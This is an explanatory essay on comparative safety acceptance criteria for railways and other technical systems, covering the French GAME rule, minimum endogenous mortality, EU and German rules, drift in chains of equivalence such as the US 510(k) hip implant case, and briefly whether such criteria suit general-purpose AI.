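# "At least as safe as before" and minimum endogenous mortality: comparative safety criteria for new technical systems, and whether they suit AI

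## What a risk acceptance criterion is

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding when the risk left in a technical system is low enough to put the system into service. Engineers can almost always make a railway, a chemical plant or a car safer, but they can never make it perfectly safe, so at some point an operator or a public authority has to accept the remaining risk. Some criteria set a numerical limit on that risk. Comparative criteria accept a new system if it is at least as safe as what people already use, or if it adds very little to the dangers people already face.

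Suppose a city has built a driverless metro line and wants to open it. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for urban trains that run without a driver or attendant, covers the safety requirements that have to make up for the missing staff. Even if the builder has met all of them, a train might still start while people are boarding, or fail to stop for someone who has fallen onto the track. Engineers can estimate how often such failures will happen, but their estimates do not determine whether that is rare enough, and two competent officials with the same file may well disagree.

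Many railway companies judge risks with a matrix that sets probability against severity and colours each cell green, yellow or red. According to van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, each company chooses the boundary values itself, so one company may class as unacceptable a risk that another would only consider reducing. An agreed criterion removes that choice from the people filling in the matrix.

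### Risk, hazard and the people exposed

Most of this vocabulary comes from a standard written by CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. *Railway applications*, a 2024 amendment to the first part of that standard, currently defines risk as the combination of how often a loss occurs and how severe it is. For safety purposes, the loss is harm, which means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Because the definition combines frequency and severity, a sprained ankle every week and a fatal collision every few decades might be comparable risks, depending on how much worse one considers a death than a sprained ankle.

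CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), a report on how to set safety requirements for signalling, defines a hazard as an object, condition or state that could lead to an accident. The accident is the event that does the harm. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) gives the example of a train that moves when it should not. This hazard may lead to a collision if the train is going too fast on the open line, or to a passenger falling if it is in a station with its doors open. The train's designer controls how often the hazard arises, but the number of casualties also depends on factors outside the train, such as how full the platform is and whether other equipment triggers emergency braking.

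Individual risk is the yearly chance that the system kills or hurts one exposed person. Collective risk is the risk of accidents that kill or hurt many people at once (the 2001 report uses the term more loosely, for any risk to a group). Two systems can have the same individual risk but different collective risks. For example, one metro with 50,000 regular passengers might have one passenger death each year, in separate accidents, while another of the same size has no deaths for 49 years and then fifty in a single collision. Over the 50 years, the average passenger's individual risk is one in 50,000 per year on both, but hardly anyone would regard the two records as equivalent. CENELEC describes society's attitude to catastrophes as "ambivalent" and allows for risk aversion factors, which give extra weight to avoiding them. Whether to use such factors, and how large to make them, is a political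 judgement that a criterion based only on individual risk leaves out.

It also matters whose risk is being considered. The sample hazard lists in CENELEC's *Railway applications*, a 2007 guide to applying the railway standard, separate passengers, railway workers and the railway's neighbours. Removing the driver from a train takes one worker out of danger but may make passengers slightly less safe, or safer, and a single total for all groups would hide these separate effects.

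### Why the unit of exposure matters

To calculate a death rate, one divides the number of deaths by the kilometres people travelled, the hours they spent travelling, or the number of people who travelled during the year. The choice of divisor can reverse the result of a comparison. The invented figures below describe an old metro line and a faster new one that reaches further into the suburbs, so it has fewer passengers but each spends more time on board.

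| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Regular passengers | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours each spends on board per year | 400 | 500 |
| Average speed | 30 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Passenger deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Deaths per 100 million passenger-hours | 5 | 5 |
| Deaths per million passengers per year | 20 | 25 |

Each line has one death and 20 million passenger-hours a year. The new line is a third safer than the old one per kilometre, equally safe per hour, and a quarter more dangerous per person-year, the unit of individual risk. Whether it is "at least as safe" therefore depends on the unit used.

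Each choice is reasonable for some purpose. Distance suits a traveller choosing how to make a given journey, though it favours fast transport. Time on board suits comparisons between activities that have nothing to do with distance. Risk per person-year measures how using the line affects a commuter's chance of surviving the year, but it makes a system look worse simply because people use it more. Railway engineers use more than one unit. The 2001 signalling report expresses its overall safety target in deaths per person-hour, and CENELEC's 2024 amendment allows engineers to count equipment failures per unit of distance or per cycle of operation where that is more relevant than time. Cycles suit a train door, which wears each time it opens and closes, however far the train has travelled.

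An absolute limit specifies the unit for measuring risk, so that choice is settled before anyone applies the limit. Under a comparative rule, people can dispute the unit again for each new system, and the party seeking approval has an interest in which one is chosen.

### Absolute and comparative criteria

An absolute criterion is a fixed risk limit, set without reference to any existing system. The version of the European Union's common safety method for railways that van Veen described in 2014 contained one. Railways must follow this method when they change something, and the criterion applied to technical systems whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophe. If such a failure occurred no more than once in a billion operating hours, the railway did not have to reduce the risk further. A device that runs day and night accumulates 8,760 hours a year, so at the limit it would fail in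 this way about once in 114,000 years. A network with a thousand of these devices would have one such failure about every 114 years. The limit applies regardless of how the old equipment performed, so a railway may replace equipment that was ten times safer than the limit with something less safe.

A comparative criterion starts from a baseline, which is an existing level of risk used for comparison with the new system. The baseline can come from two quite different sources.

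GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* or "globally at least equivalent", takes its baseline from existing technology. This French rule requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. The system in service that sets the required level is called the reference system. For the driverless metro, it might be an existing line with drivers. Older standards and much of the literature call the rule GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good".

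Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) takes the lowest yearly death rate of any age group as its baseline and allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction to it. An engineer applying MEM to the metro therefore does not need to find another metro for comparison. MEM still belongs with the comparative rules, because the justification for its limit is a comparison with a risk that people already bear, and a critic of MEM has to challenge that comparison. It does resemble an absolute criterion in one respect, since the limit is a fixed number once the death rate and the fraction are settled.

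The 2001 signalling report gives more than one way to derive a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a given hazard may occur. An engineer can estimate the individual risk explicitly, from how often the hazard would lead to an accident and how often the accident would kill, and check it against a limit. GAMAB-type methods, as CENELEC describes them, instead derive the rate from the performance of existing systems and do not explicitly determine the resulting risk. If trains on the old metro line moved unexpectedly at a platform once in two million operating hours, that rate becomes the maximum for the new line, and nobody has to calculate how many passengers such a movement would kill.

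This saves a lot of work in practice, and nobody has the unpleasant task of naming an acceptable number of deaths. But it relies on an assumption that van Veen states when discussing changes to a railway: "The premise is that the current situation is safe." That premise is reasonable for Western European railways, where serious accidents are rare, but it would not be for a reference system with a bad record. A comparative rule alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

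### How the railway standard came to list both

GAME comes from French law on guided transport, which includes metros and tramways, and MEM comes from German safety science. The attempt to build a single European railway market brought the two together. In the 2001 report, CENELEC observes that different national approaches to safety, as well as incompatible technology, had kept Europe's railways from working together. A supplier whose signalling had satisfied the authority in one country could not assume that the next country's authority would give the same safety argument any weight.

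The common railway standard, EN 50126, dealt with the problem by listing the national rules side by side. It included the British rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", alongside GAMAB and MEM. Under ALARP, an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is out of proportion to the safety it would add.

CENELEC published that list as guidance, not as a set of requirements. In the original edition, *EN 50126 : 1999* (1999), the principles appear in Annex D, "Examples of some risk acceptance principles", which CENELEC marked as informative. Informative text explains or illustrates, while normative text contains the requirements a user has to meet to claim compliance. CENELEC renumbered the document EN 50126-1 in 2006. The guide that followed in 2007 gave the three principles their own chapter and listed the Copenhagen Metro, a driverless system, among its examples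 of setting acceptance criteria. This too was only guidance, and CENELEC stated in it that the railway authority, together with the safety regulator, remains responsible for accepting methods and setting targets.

The 2017 revision moved the list of three principles to the second part of the standard, EN 50126-2. The new first part, CENELEC's *EN 50126-1:2017* (2017), has an annex on calibrating risk matrices but none on the principles. A CENELEC draft of the second part, *Railway Applications* (2015), placed them in Annex B, and the final text has them in Annex A. That annex is also informative. Neither GAME nor MEM has been a requirement of EN 50126 in either edition, and where French operators must satisfy GAME, it is because French law requires it.

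The main body of the 2017 text, which is normative, does include comparison with an existing system as one of three permitted ways to show that a risk is acceptable. A railway can follow a code of practice, such as a rule on how quickly a train must be able to brake. It can also compare the design with a reference system, as it might for a station platform, which builders have constructed in much the same way for 170 years. Or it can carry out what CENELEC calls explicit risk estimation, working through each hazard and its likelihood. The French principle of equivalence for the system as a whole remains in the annex, along with MEM and ALARP, and the 2017 edition describes all three as methods for defining acceptance criteria.

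The arrangement is still in force. In April 2026 the EU listed EN 50126-2 in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard under the rail interoperability directive, so products that conform to it are presumed to meet the directive's essential requirements. A review that ended in May 2026 confirmed the text.

### When there is no predecessor

The comparative rules were developed around systems that usually had a predecessor. A new metro line replaces an older line or buses, and a driverless train does a job that drivers did before. Automated cars can likewise be compared with human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023), a review of safety arguments for such vehicles, lists GAMAB and MEM among the criteria widely used in other sectors. It reports that more attention now goes to a "positive risk balance", the requirement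 that automated driving cause less harm in total than human driving.

General-purpose AI models, which write text, produce software and answer questions in almost any field, fit this pattern less well. Some of their uses have a predecessor, such as a search engine or a human adviser. Others may have none, and then the railway procedure offers only explicit risk analysis, which is weakest when there is no predecessor. Van Veen warns that when a subject is wholly new, most of the data will be educated guesses, and the analyst may overlook something that later proves decisive because people can identify only the risks they can imagine. CENELEC likewise does not expect a risk assessment always to find hazards "beyond the limits of current knowledge". MEM does not need a reference system, but it does require an estimate of how many people the new system will kill.

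## The case for "at least as safe as the system it replaces"

Where a predecessor exists, GAME lets a city open a metro line even if the city and its safety authority never agree on how many deaths a year the line may cause, or on how much to spend to prevent one. An absolute criterion would require them to set the number of deaths, and ALARP would require at least a rough price for preventing one, because otherwise nobody can say that a safety measure costs too much for what it achieves.

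The criterion still implicitly puts a price on safety. Whoever built the old line decided how much to spend on its brakes and platform edges, and a new line that is only as safe keeps the same trade-off. But the public has seen the results over years of service, which is a firmer basis for accepting that trade-off than a forecast would be.

The operating record also contains information that no analyst could have written down in advance. On a metro that has run for years, passengers have forced doors, cameras have misted over and tired staff have misread procedures. The accident figures reflect all of these events, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

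GAME also prevents an authority from trading safety for savings, which passengers would probably never hear about. Suppose a supplier offers signalling that is cheaper but slightly more dangerous, and argues that the savings would pay for more trains. An authority with an absolute limit could agree if the risk stayed under the limit, but one applying GAME would have to refuse, because the supplier must prove that safety has not declined.

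### What the French decree requires

In France the rule is law for metros, tramways and similar systems, and the government has since extended it to automated road transport. Article 3 of *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* covers every new guided public transport system and every part of an existing one. Designers and builders must make the overall level of safety at least equivalent to one of two baselines. The first is the existing level of safety, allowing for how the *règles de l'art* ("rules of the art") have developed since. These are the standards, technical guides and official recommendations that engineers in the field follow. The second is the level reached by systems or subsystems with comparable services or functions, allowing for experience with them. The requirement covers the safety of users, operating staff and third parties, such as pedestrians crossing a tram line.

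The applicant, normally the local transport authority, appoints a qualified body to assess whether the system can meet this objective throughout its life. That body must be independent of the client, designer, builder and operator.

Article 3 contains no number and no method. For the method, engineers use *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. Following the guide is voluntary, but a project that does so is presumed to comply with the law. A project that uses another method needs an independent assessment of that method and formal acceptance by the state's inspectors.

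STRMTG reads "overall" as a requirement to manage the risks of the whole system, not only to show that total expected deaths have not risen. It considers every guided transport system unique because the parts fit together and into their surroundings differently each time. Proving each part safe is therefore not enough. For example, a train door and a platform door may both work perfectly, and a passenger may still be trapped in the gap between them. The builder has to identify the risks of the system as a whole, derive requirements for each part and interface, and track those requirements through to operation and maintenance.

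### Standards first, comparison second

Binding technical regulations always apply. Beyond them, STRMTG accepts three ways of showing that a safety measure is sufficient: conformity with recognised standards, comparison with an existing system, and explicit risk analysis. A project may combine them. Comparison gives the rule its name, but it is not the preferred method.

Recognised standards have priority. The versions that apply are those in force when the project settles how it will demonstrate safety. For a new system, these versions are then frozen so that the builder does not have to redesign a half-finished line whenever a standard is revised. Conformity with these standards is the lowest level of safety that STRMTG accepts without further justification. A project may propose other requirements if it can show that they are equivalent.

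Comparison is for cases where no relevant standard applies. The engineer chooses a reference system already in service, lists every difference between it and the new system, and assesses each one. If a difference reduces safety, the project team has to address it. The advantage is that the team need not repeat a safety demonstration that someone else has already made.

Explicit risk analysis covers what remains, mostly innovations and new designs that have no reference system, although a project may also choose this method. For each potential accident, engineers show that the design meets a safety objective set in advance. The guide has no general figure for that objective, so the project has to base its standard of acceptable safety on something other than a predecessor.

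STRMTG's guide gives one worked example, a model table entry for the train-door function that detects an obstruction in the doorway, such as a passenger's arm. The method of demonstration is conformity with recognised standards, here the European standard EN 14752. The table lists differences from a reference system as "not applicable" and the GAME assessment as "OK", and the item is closed.

Nobody in this example has compared the new door with an old one. The manufacturer meets the "at least as safe as before" criterion by building the door to the current standard, so any comparison with earlier doors is indirect and depends on whether the committee that wrote the standard drew on experience with them. If the manufacturer had used a sensor that no standard covered but that another French metro had used for five years, it could have compared the two installations. With an entirely new kind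 of sensor, it would have had to analyse the risk explicitly.

So GAME is less purely comparative in practice than its name suggests. This is probably a strength, since a standard can draw on experience from hundreds of installations rather than from a single reference system. But it also means that the French record is not straightforward evidence that comparison works on its own.

### What may serve as a reference

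When a project relies on comparison, the reference determines how safe it has to be. A builder would prefer an undemanding reference, and STRMTG sets several conditions that limit the choice.

The reference system must have been in service for at least two years with a good record, which STRMTG defines as one in which no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. Counting near-accidents helps because they are more common than accidents and so reveal problems sooner. But two years with a good record reveals very little about the risk of a collision that might happen once in several decades.

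The reference system must also be of the same type as the new one, so a metro is compared with a metro and a tramway with a tramway, except for functions that several types share. The two systems must also do similar things and operate in similar ways. STRMTG doubts that a comparable system always exists for the way a tramway fits into its streets. Whether a junction is acceptable depends on local traffic, speeds and the mix of road users, which are hard to transfer from one site to another. If two tram junctions in the same country can be too different to compare, the method applies to fewer cases than it first appears to.

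Foreign reference systems must pass a further check. A system in the European Union, or in a state with equivalent rules under an agreement with the Union, qualifies if an independent, approved body has assessed it against standards that the French inspectors recognise. Otherwise the inspectors decide case by case. A project may use different references for different subsystems, but STRMTG prefers few, because each additional one creates another interface that no reference covers.

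The engineer must also identify every gap between today's standards and those that governed the reference system, and either close it or justify it. A builder therefore cannot copy a fifteen-year-old metro and ignore what engineers have learned since. Under the decree's wording, the development of standards has to be considered only in the comparison with the existing level of safety. STRMTG's guide is somewhat stricter and extends this to comparisons with other systems.

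STRMTG also says that equivalence to an existing system cannot justify opening a new one if the existing system's safety is unsatisfactory. This condition is sensible, but it requires a judgement that GAME was supposed to make unnecessary. To call the reference system unsatisfactory, an inspector needs a standard of safety that comes from somewhere else.

### What may not be offset

STRMTG does not count the safety gained when a new tramway draws travellers off the roads, because counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future guided transport. Adding up all the consequences of a new tramway would often make it look very safe. Suppose a line draws enough people out of their cars to prevent three road deaths a year. Its builder could then argue that the tramway could cause two more deaths a year than comparable ones and still leave the city better off.

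A strict utilitarian would object to excluding road traffic from the comparison. If meeting the standard of the best existing tramways makes a line too expensive to build, people keep driving, and some of them die in crashes that the tramway would have prevented. The reply is that road traffic is so dangerous that almost any tramway would pass the comparison, so a rule that allowed it would hardly constrain anyone. It would also let a builder benefit from the danger of a system it did not build. Which argument is stronger probably depends on how often the stricter requirement stops a line from being built, and the guide contains no evidence on that.

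STRMTG also refuses to let better protection against individual accidents offset worse protection against collective ones. Suppose that platform doors would prevent one death a year from falls onto the track, while a cheaper signalling system would add an expected half a death a year from collisions. The line would fail STRMTG's test even though total expected deaths would decrease. STRMTG cites the severity of collective accidents and their potential impact in the media, which it connects with public aversion. It thus settles how to treat catastrophes, which a rule based only on total deaths would leave open. The guide does not similarly ban offsetting between passengers, staff and third parties.

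If one structural feature falls short, the project must compensate with another structural feature or with an operational measure such as more frequent maintenance. For instance, a tram with a weaker emergency brake might run at a lower speed. Because this compensation acts on the risk that the shortfall created, it is much easier to check than a gain elsewhere in the system.

STRMTG also considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable for a whole system, because too many factors interact. For a single function, such as a braking command, quantitative analysis may be the best method available. The French authority therefore does not base its decision on a new line's total death rate, although a newcomer would probably expect "at least as safe overall" to refer to that figure.

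### How exact "the same" has to be

German railway law contains a similar rule with a different baseline. Under the *Eisenbahn-Bau- und Betriebsordnung* (EBO), which regulates the building and operation of railways, installations and vehicles are safe enough if they comply with its provisions and, where it has none, with the recognised rules of technology. Engineers may depart from those rules if they prove at least the same safety (*mindestens gleiche Sicherheit*) as following them would give. The comparison is with the same installation built according to the rules, so nobody has to find a similar one with a good safety record. But the rules seldom specify a level of risk, so the engineer first has to work out what level they imply.

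*Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln* (Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach, 2009) offers a way to decide when two levels of safety are the same. The paper, by three Siemens engineers, is about suspected defects in railway equipment already in service, not the approval of new equipment. An operator that discovers a defect could switch the equipment off, but the fallback is usually less safe than normal operation with technical protection. The operator therefore has to decide how long it can tolerate the defect, and with what precautions, while keeping the railway at least as safe as required.

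According to Braband and colleagues, experts agree that a quantitative risk analysis gets at best the order of magnitude right. This means nobody can test whether two systems are exactly equally safe, so Braband and colleagues sort the results into classes and treat a system as being as safe as its reference if both fall into the same class. Their scale for how often a dangerous condition occurs runs from daily to once in a million years, and most steps are roughly a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten.

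Points are the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. Suppose a defect can make them move under a train, and this has happened once in five years on a network with 200 sets of points. The estimate for one set is then once in 1,000 years. The method combines the frequency class of this estimate with the safety requirement for the function to give a deadline for the repair, which the engineers cap at 60 months. The deadline would be the same if the true interval were 900 or 1,100 years.

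This fairly reflects what the evidence can support, but it sets a rather generous standard for equivalence. Within one class, the worst system may have dangerous failures about three times as often as the best. A supplier who applied the same reading to new equipment could let dangerous failures become about three times as frequent and still claim at least the same safety. Two nearly identical systems may also land in different classes if they fall on either side of a boundary.

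### The European version

Regulation 402/2013, which sets out the common safety method, allows the same three acceptance principles as the main text of EN 50126: codes of practice, a reference system or explicit risk estimation (European Commission, 2013). Unlike STRMTG, it does not rank them, as Jovicic (2017) confirms in the EU railway agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*. The company making the change (the "proposer") chooses which principle to use, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one.

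The conditions on a reference system are close to the French ones. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country where the company is making the change. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to the new system's. If it meets these conditions, the risks it covers count as acceptable. Where the new system deviates from it, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe or add further measures. As in the German approach, a company that departs from a code of practice must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

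There are also numerical limits for explicit risk estimation. Until 2015 the only limit was one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added a less strict limit of one failure per ten million operating hours for failures that could directly cause an accident that affects very few people and kills at least one. At that rate, a device that runs continuously would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years.

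The European Commission also renamed these figures "harmonised design targets", to distinguish them from the acceptance of risk on a railway as a whole. They apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems but not to purely mechanical ones, and no country may use them as an overall target for its network. Jovicic explains that an overall criterion is not currently possible because railways are too complex and varied. STRMTG doubts purely numerical proof for a whole metro for much the same reason.

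The existing level of safety still matters when companies apply the targets, even though the targets look absolute. Jovicic describes them as corresponding to current safety levels in European railways. If a country needs a stricter target to maintain its existing level of safety, it may demand one, but only by notifying a national rule. A company may use a less demanding target for a particular hazard if it can show that the existing level will be maintained.

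### Can a chain of comparisons drift?

Risk can accumulate over a series of comparisons even if each one looks sound. Suppose that every new generation of a signalling system is 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, a difference too small to show up in accident statistics. Each supplier can say in good faith that its product is as safe as its predecessor, yet after ten generations the risk is 63 per cent higher. "At least as safe" fails to prevent this only because engineers cannot measure safety exactly.

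The best-known documented case comes from US medical device regulation. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can bring many devices to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The predicate may itself have reached the market this way, so the chain of comparisons can lead back to devices sold before the device law of 1976, many of which the FDA had never reviewed for safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the process was concerned with equivalence, not safety.

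Under this system, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket, without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the decades-long series of clearances behind it to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, early designs that surgeons had largely abandoned. An Institute of Medicine committee had concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process could not reliably screen devices for safety, and had recommended replacing it.

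The hip implant is not an exact example of a steady decline of 5 per cent per generation. No one had ever shown that its predecessors were safe enough, and the design also changed along the way, so comparing each implant with the previous one gave less and less information about how it compared with the first. But any chain of equivalence could fail in these ways, including a chain of metro systems.

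Some of the French conditions would have helped. American law disqualifies a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but a manufacturer's voluntary recall does not disqualify it by itself. STRMTG's conditions exclude any reference with a known safety defect, and inspectors can refuse one whose safety they consider unsatisfactory, so the abandoned hips would almost certainly have been rejected. The two-year minimum is less reassuring, since many of the ASR's failures took longer than that to appear.

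The obligation to compare the reference system with current standards gives stronger protection against drift, because standards do not change each time a supplier completes a project. However, STRMTG reserves comparison with a reference system for cases where no relevant standard applies. The protection is therefore weakest where a reference system is most needed, for features that no standard covers. For those features, the project depends on the reference system's record and the assessors' judgement.

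STRMTG's preference for a recently commissioned reference system keeps builders from matching an obsolete metro, which matters if safety has improved. But if safety has been declining, the most recent system is the worst one to match. The guide has no procedure for tracing which systems the reference was itself compared with. A simple remedy would be to compare each new system with both the latest system and an early, well-documented one.

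The classes of Braband and colleagues limit how far safety can decline over successive replacements. If "equivalent" meant "no more than three times as dangerous as the predecessor", four replacements could multiply the risk by 81. If it means "in the same class as the predecessor", and the class boundaries stay fixed, the fourth replacement is still in the original class, so the total decline can never exceed the width of that class. A coarse measure with fixed boundaries can thus protect better over time than a finer one that compares each system only with its predecessor.

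The EU regulation's requirement that a reference system would still qualify for approval has a similar purpose, since each system in the chain must then meet today's conditions. This gives the chain an independent basis if the reference would qualify by meeting current standards, but if it would qualify only by comparison with yet another system, that system's safety has to be justified in turn.

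The EU also monitors safety outcomes. The *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) gives each country "national reference values", the highest tolerable risk for passengers, staff, level-crossing users and other groups. The EU's railway agency was to calculate them from recent accident data only twice, in 2009 and 2011. This schedule makes them useful against drift, because a slow decline in safety cannot lower the baseline.

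Every year the agency compares recent performance with these values and allows a tolerance of 20 per cent. If all of a country's railway risk grew at the rate in the signalling example, the fourth generation would exceed this tolerance. A country whose safety performance has probably deteriorated must explain the causes and, if appropriate, submit an improvement plan.

The check is fairly lenient. For passengers there are two reference values, one per kilometre that trains run and one per kilometre that passengers travel, and meeting either is enough. If the average exceeds the tolerance, the agency leaves out the worst recent accident when it was more severe than any in the data behind the reference value. This keeps one disaster from dominating the average, but it may also hide a decline in safety that shows up as a rare disaster. The European Commission also exempted metros, trams and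 other light rail from the decision, so it doesn't cover most of the systems for which France wrote GAME. For a new French metro, protection against slow decline depends on the standards that apply to it and on whether the assessors look further back than the last system approved.

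## The case for "adds little to the lowest natural death rate"

Successive approvals under MEM cannot drift in this way, because every new system has to meet the same limit of one death a year per 100,000 people exposed, regardless of how its predecessor performed. Since MEM needs no reference system, engineers can apply it even to a country's first magnetic levitation line.

MEM also works better when the existing system is unsafe. The older of the two invented metro lines described earlier killed 20 in every million regular passengers a year. A new line that was equally dangerous would pass a simple comparison with it, but both lines would exceed MEM's limit of 10 per million. MEM thus provides a figure for "satisfactory", which French inspectors lack when they judge a reference system.

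The other main argument for MEM is fairness. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the aim of getting the most safety for society's money from the aim of keeping every member of society below a given level of risk. MEM serves the second aim. Suppose only 300 people use a remote station whose curved platform has a dangerous gap. Rebuilding the platform would cost a lot and prevent few deaths, so a cost-benefit analysis might well recommend leaving it alone. Under MEM, the operator has to act if each of those 300 people faces a risk of death above one in 100,000 a year, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

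The criterion compares the added risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die, so an increase that is small for that group is proportionally even smaller for everyone else. The railway standard uses a yearly death rate of 2 in 10,000 for children between 5 and 15, and an added risk of 1 in 100,000 raises that rate by 5 per cent. For an old person with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, the same added risk raises that chance by only 0.02 per cent.

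Some summaries leave this point out. *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post for software engineers, describes MEM as a minimal increase in overall death rates compared with those of the existing population. Taken literally, that rule would be far weaker, because about 1.2 per cent of Germans die each year, most of them old, and 5 per cent of that is 60 in 100,000 people a year.

### From safety science to the railway standard

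Engineers usually trace minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) to Albert Kuhlmann of TÜV Rheinland, a German technical inspection body. His textbook *Einführung in die Sicherheitswissenschaft* (1981) appeared in English in 1986 as *Introduction to Safety Science*. It treated safety as a science in its own right, in which one could compare the risks of technology with those of ordinary life.

Other German engineers were considering similar ideas. In a lecture to the Association of German Engineers, *Wo liegen die Grenzen der Sicherheit in der Schiffstechnik?* ("Where are the limits of safety in ship technology?"), Krappinger (1981) devoted one part to "accepted mortality rates" and another to whether these rates could be used to decide how safe a ship should be.

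EN 50126 brought MEM to railway engineers across Europe in 1999. In its 2001 signalling report, CENELEC devoted a section to MEM as one of the methods for deriving a tolerable hazard rate, and left the choice of criterion to national or European law.

### How the limit is derived

The derivation starts from the yearly death rate at each age. In developed countries this rate is lowest between 5 and 15, and the standard puts it at 2 in 10,000. A new transport system must not increase it "significantly". Commentators, among them Hendrik Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, explain what this means by assuming that each person is exposed to about twenty technical systems. If the twenty may together add no more than the lowest death rate itself, each may add one twentieth of it, or 5 per cent:

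0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001 deaths per person per year

The annex has matching limits for injuries.

| Harm to one exposed person | Highest tolerable yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10,000 |
| Light injury | 1 in 1,000 |

The number of cases allowed rises tenfold with each step down in severity. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) assesses risk. It takes the same ratio from the standard, counting one death as equal to ten serious injuries or a hundred medium ones. By that weighting, each row of the table allows the same amount of harm. But the limits apply separately, so a system that reaches all three does three times as much weighted harm as one that reaches only the limit for deaths.

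### From a yearly limit to an hourly rate

Equipment designers usually work with rates per hour. To convert the yearly limit, an engineer divides it by the number of hours a person is exposed in a year. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant and seldom leaves home may be exposed for all 8,760 hours, which gives a limit of about 1.14 deaths per billion hours. For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on the metro, the limit is 20 deaths per billion hours. The metro may therefore be 17.5 times as dangerous per hour as the plant and still add no more to the commuter's yearly risk than the plant adds to the resident's.

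This is still the rate at which one person may die, but the supplier needs to know how often a hazard may occur. Suppose the hazard is a train starting with a door open, one such start in ten leads to an accident, and the accident kills one of the 200 people on board. Each time the hazard occurs, a given passenger has one chance in 2,000 of dying. Dividing the commuter's hourly limit by this probability gives a tolerable hazard rate of once in 25,000 hours of running.

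That would use up the whole allowance on doors. If the metro had ten hazards and the engineers divided the allowance equally, a train could start with a door open only once in 250,000 hours. The result also depends heavily on whose exposure the engineers use. For a passenger who spends 1,000 hours a year on board, they would have to halve each of these rates. SBB's engineers divide the total risk among the average number of heavy users, meaning commuters, rather than among everyone who ever takes a train. This is stricter, because counting occasional passengers would lower the risk per person.

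The EU criterion that van Veen cites limits how often equipment fails, while MEM limits how often a person dies. The two are therefore not equivalent, even though the EU figure of one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours is almost the same as the MEM rate for year-round exposure. If a train contained a device that failed as often as the EU criterion allows, and each failure killed everyone on board, our commuter would face a yearly risk of one in 2 million from that device. The train could contain twenty such devices before the commuter's risk reached the MEM limit.

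### Accidents with many deaths

On a metro with 50,000 regular passengers, MEM allows an average of one death every two years. If every fatal accident killed fifty people, that would permit one accident a century. According to Haugen and Rausand, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills fifty or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. The basic MEM limit would allow such accidents fifty times as often.

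The railway standard therefore lowers the tolerable individual risk for systems in which a single accident could kill many people, and lowers it further as the possible number of deaths rises. This adjustment is called differential risk aversion, a term that still appears in CENELEC's 2015 draft.

MEM's reasoning concerns only individual risk, so the idea does not follow from it and needs a separate judgement about catastrophes. That judgement would matter a great deal if anyone applied MEM to catastrophic risks from AI.

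SBB makes a similar adjustment when it decides how much to spend on prevention. Bianco and colleagues multiply the value of preventing an accident by 0.8 times the square root of its severity. An accident with 100 deaths has a weight of 800, while a hundred accidents with one death each have a combined weight of 80. The railway would therefore pay up to ten times as much to prevent the large accident as the hundred small ones. Bianco and colleagues justify this by the public's stronger reaction to large accidents, but acknowledge that the concept is controversial. Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget would object, because the money spent on rare disasters could have prevented more deaths from ordinary accidents.

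MEM does not limit the total number of deaths either, since the total depends on how many people use the system. The TU Delft course text *Safety Standards* gives the example of a fairly safe car with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of causing a death through technical failure. An individual might well accept that risk. A hundred such cars would cause one death in a thousand years, but ten million would cause a hundred every year. The individual limit does not settle whether a transport minister should accept those hundred deaths.

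### What "endogenous" means

In medicine, an endogenous death has a cause inside the body, such as a hereditary disease, while a fatal accident is exogenous. Inger Lise Johansen uses the word this way in *Foundations and Fallacies of Risk Acceptance Criteria* (2010), where the baseline for MEM is deaths from natural causes. Haugen and Rausand define endogenous mortality in almost the opposite way, as deaths due to "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself activities and sport.

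The choice of baseline changes what the 5 per cent means. If the baseline consists of deaths from illness, twenty systems at the limit would add another 2 deaths per 10,000 children a year, doubling a child's chance of dying. But if the baseline consists of deaths from technology, and about twenty systems cause them, then one in 100,000 is the yearly risk that the average existing system already poses to a child. A new system may then be as dangerous as the average old one, which brings MEM close to GAME.

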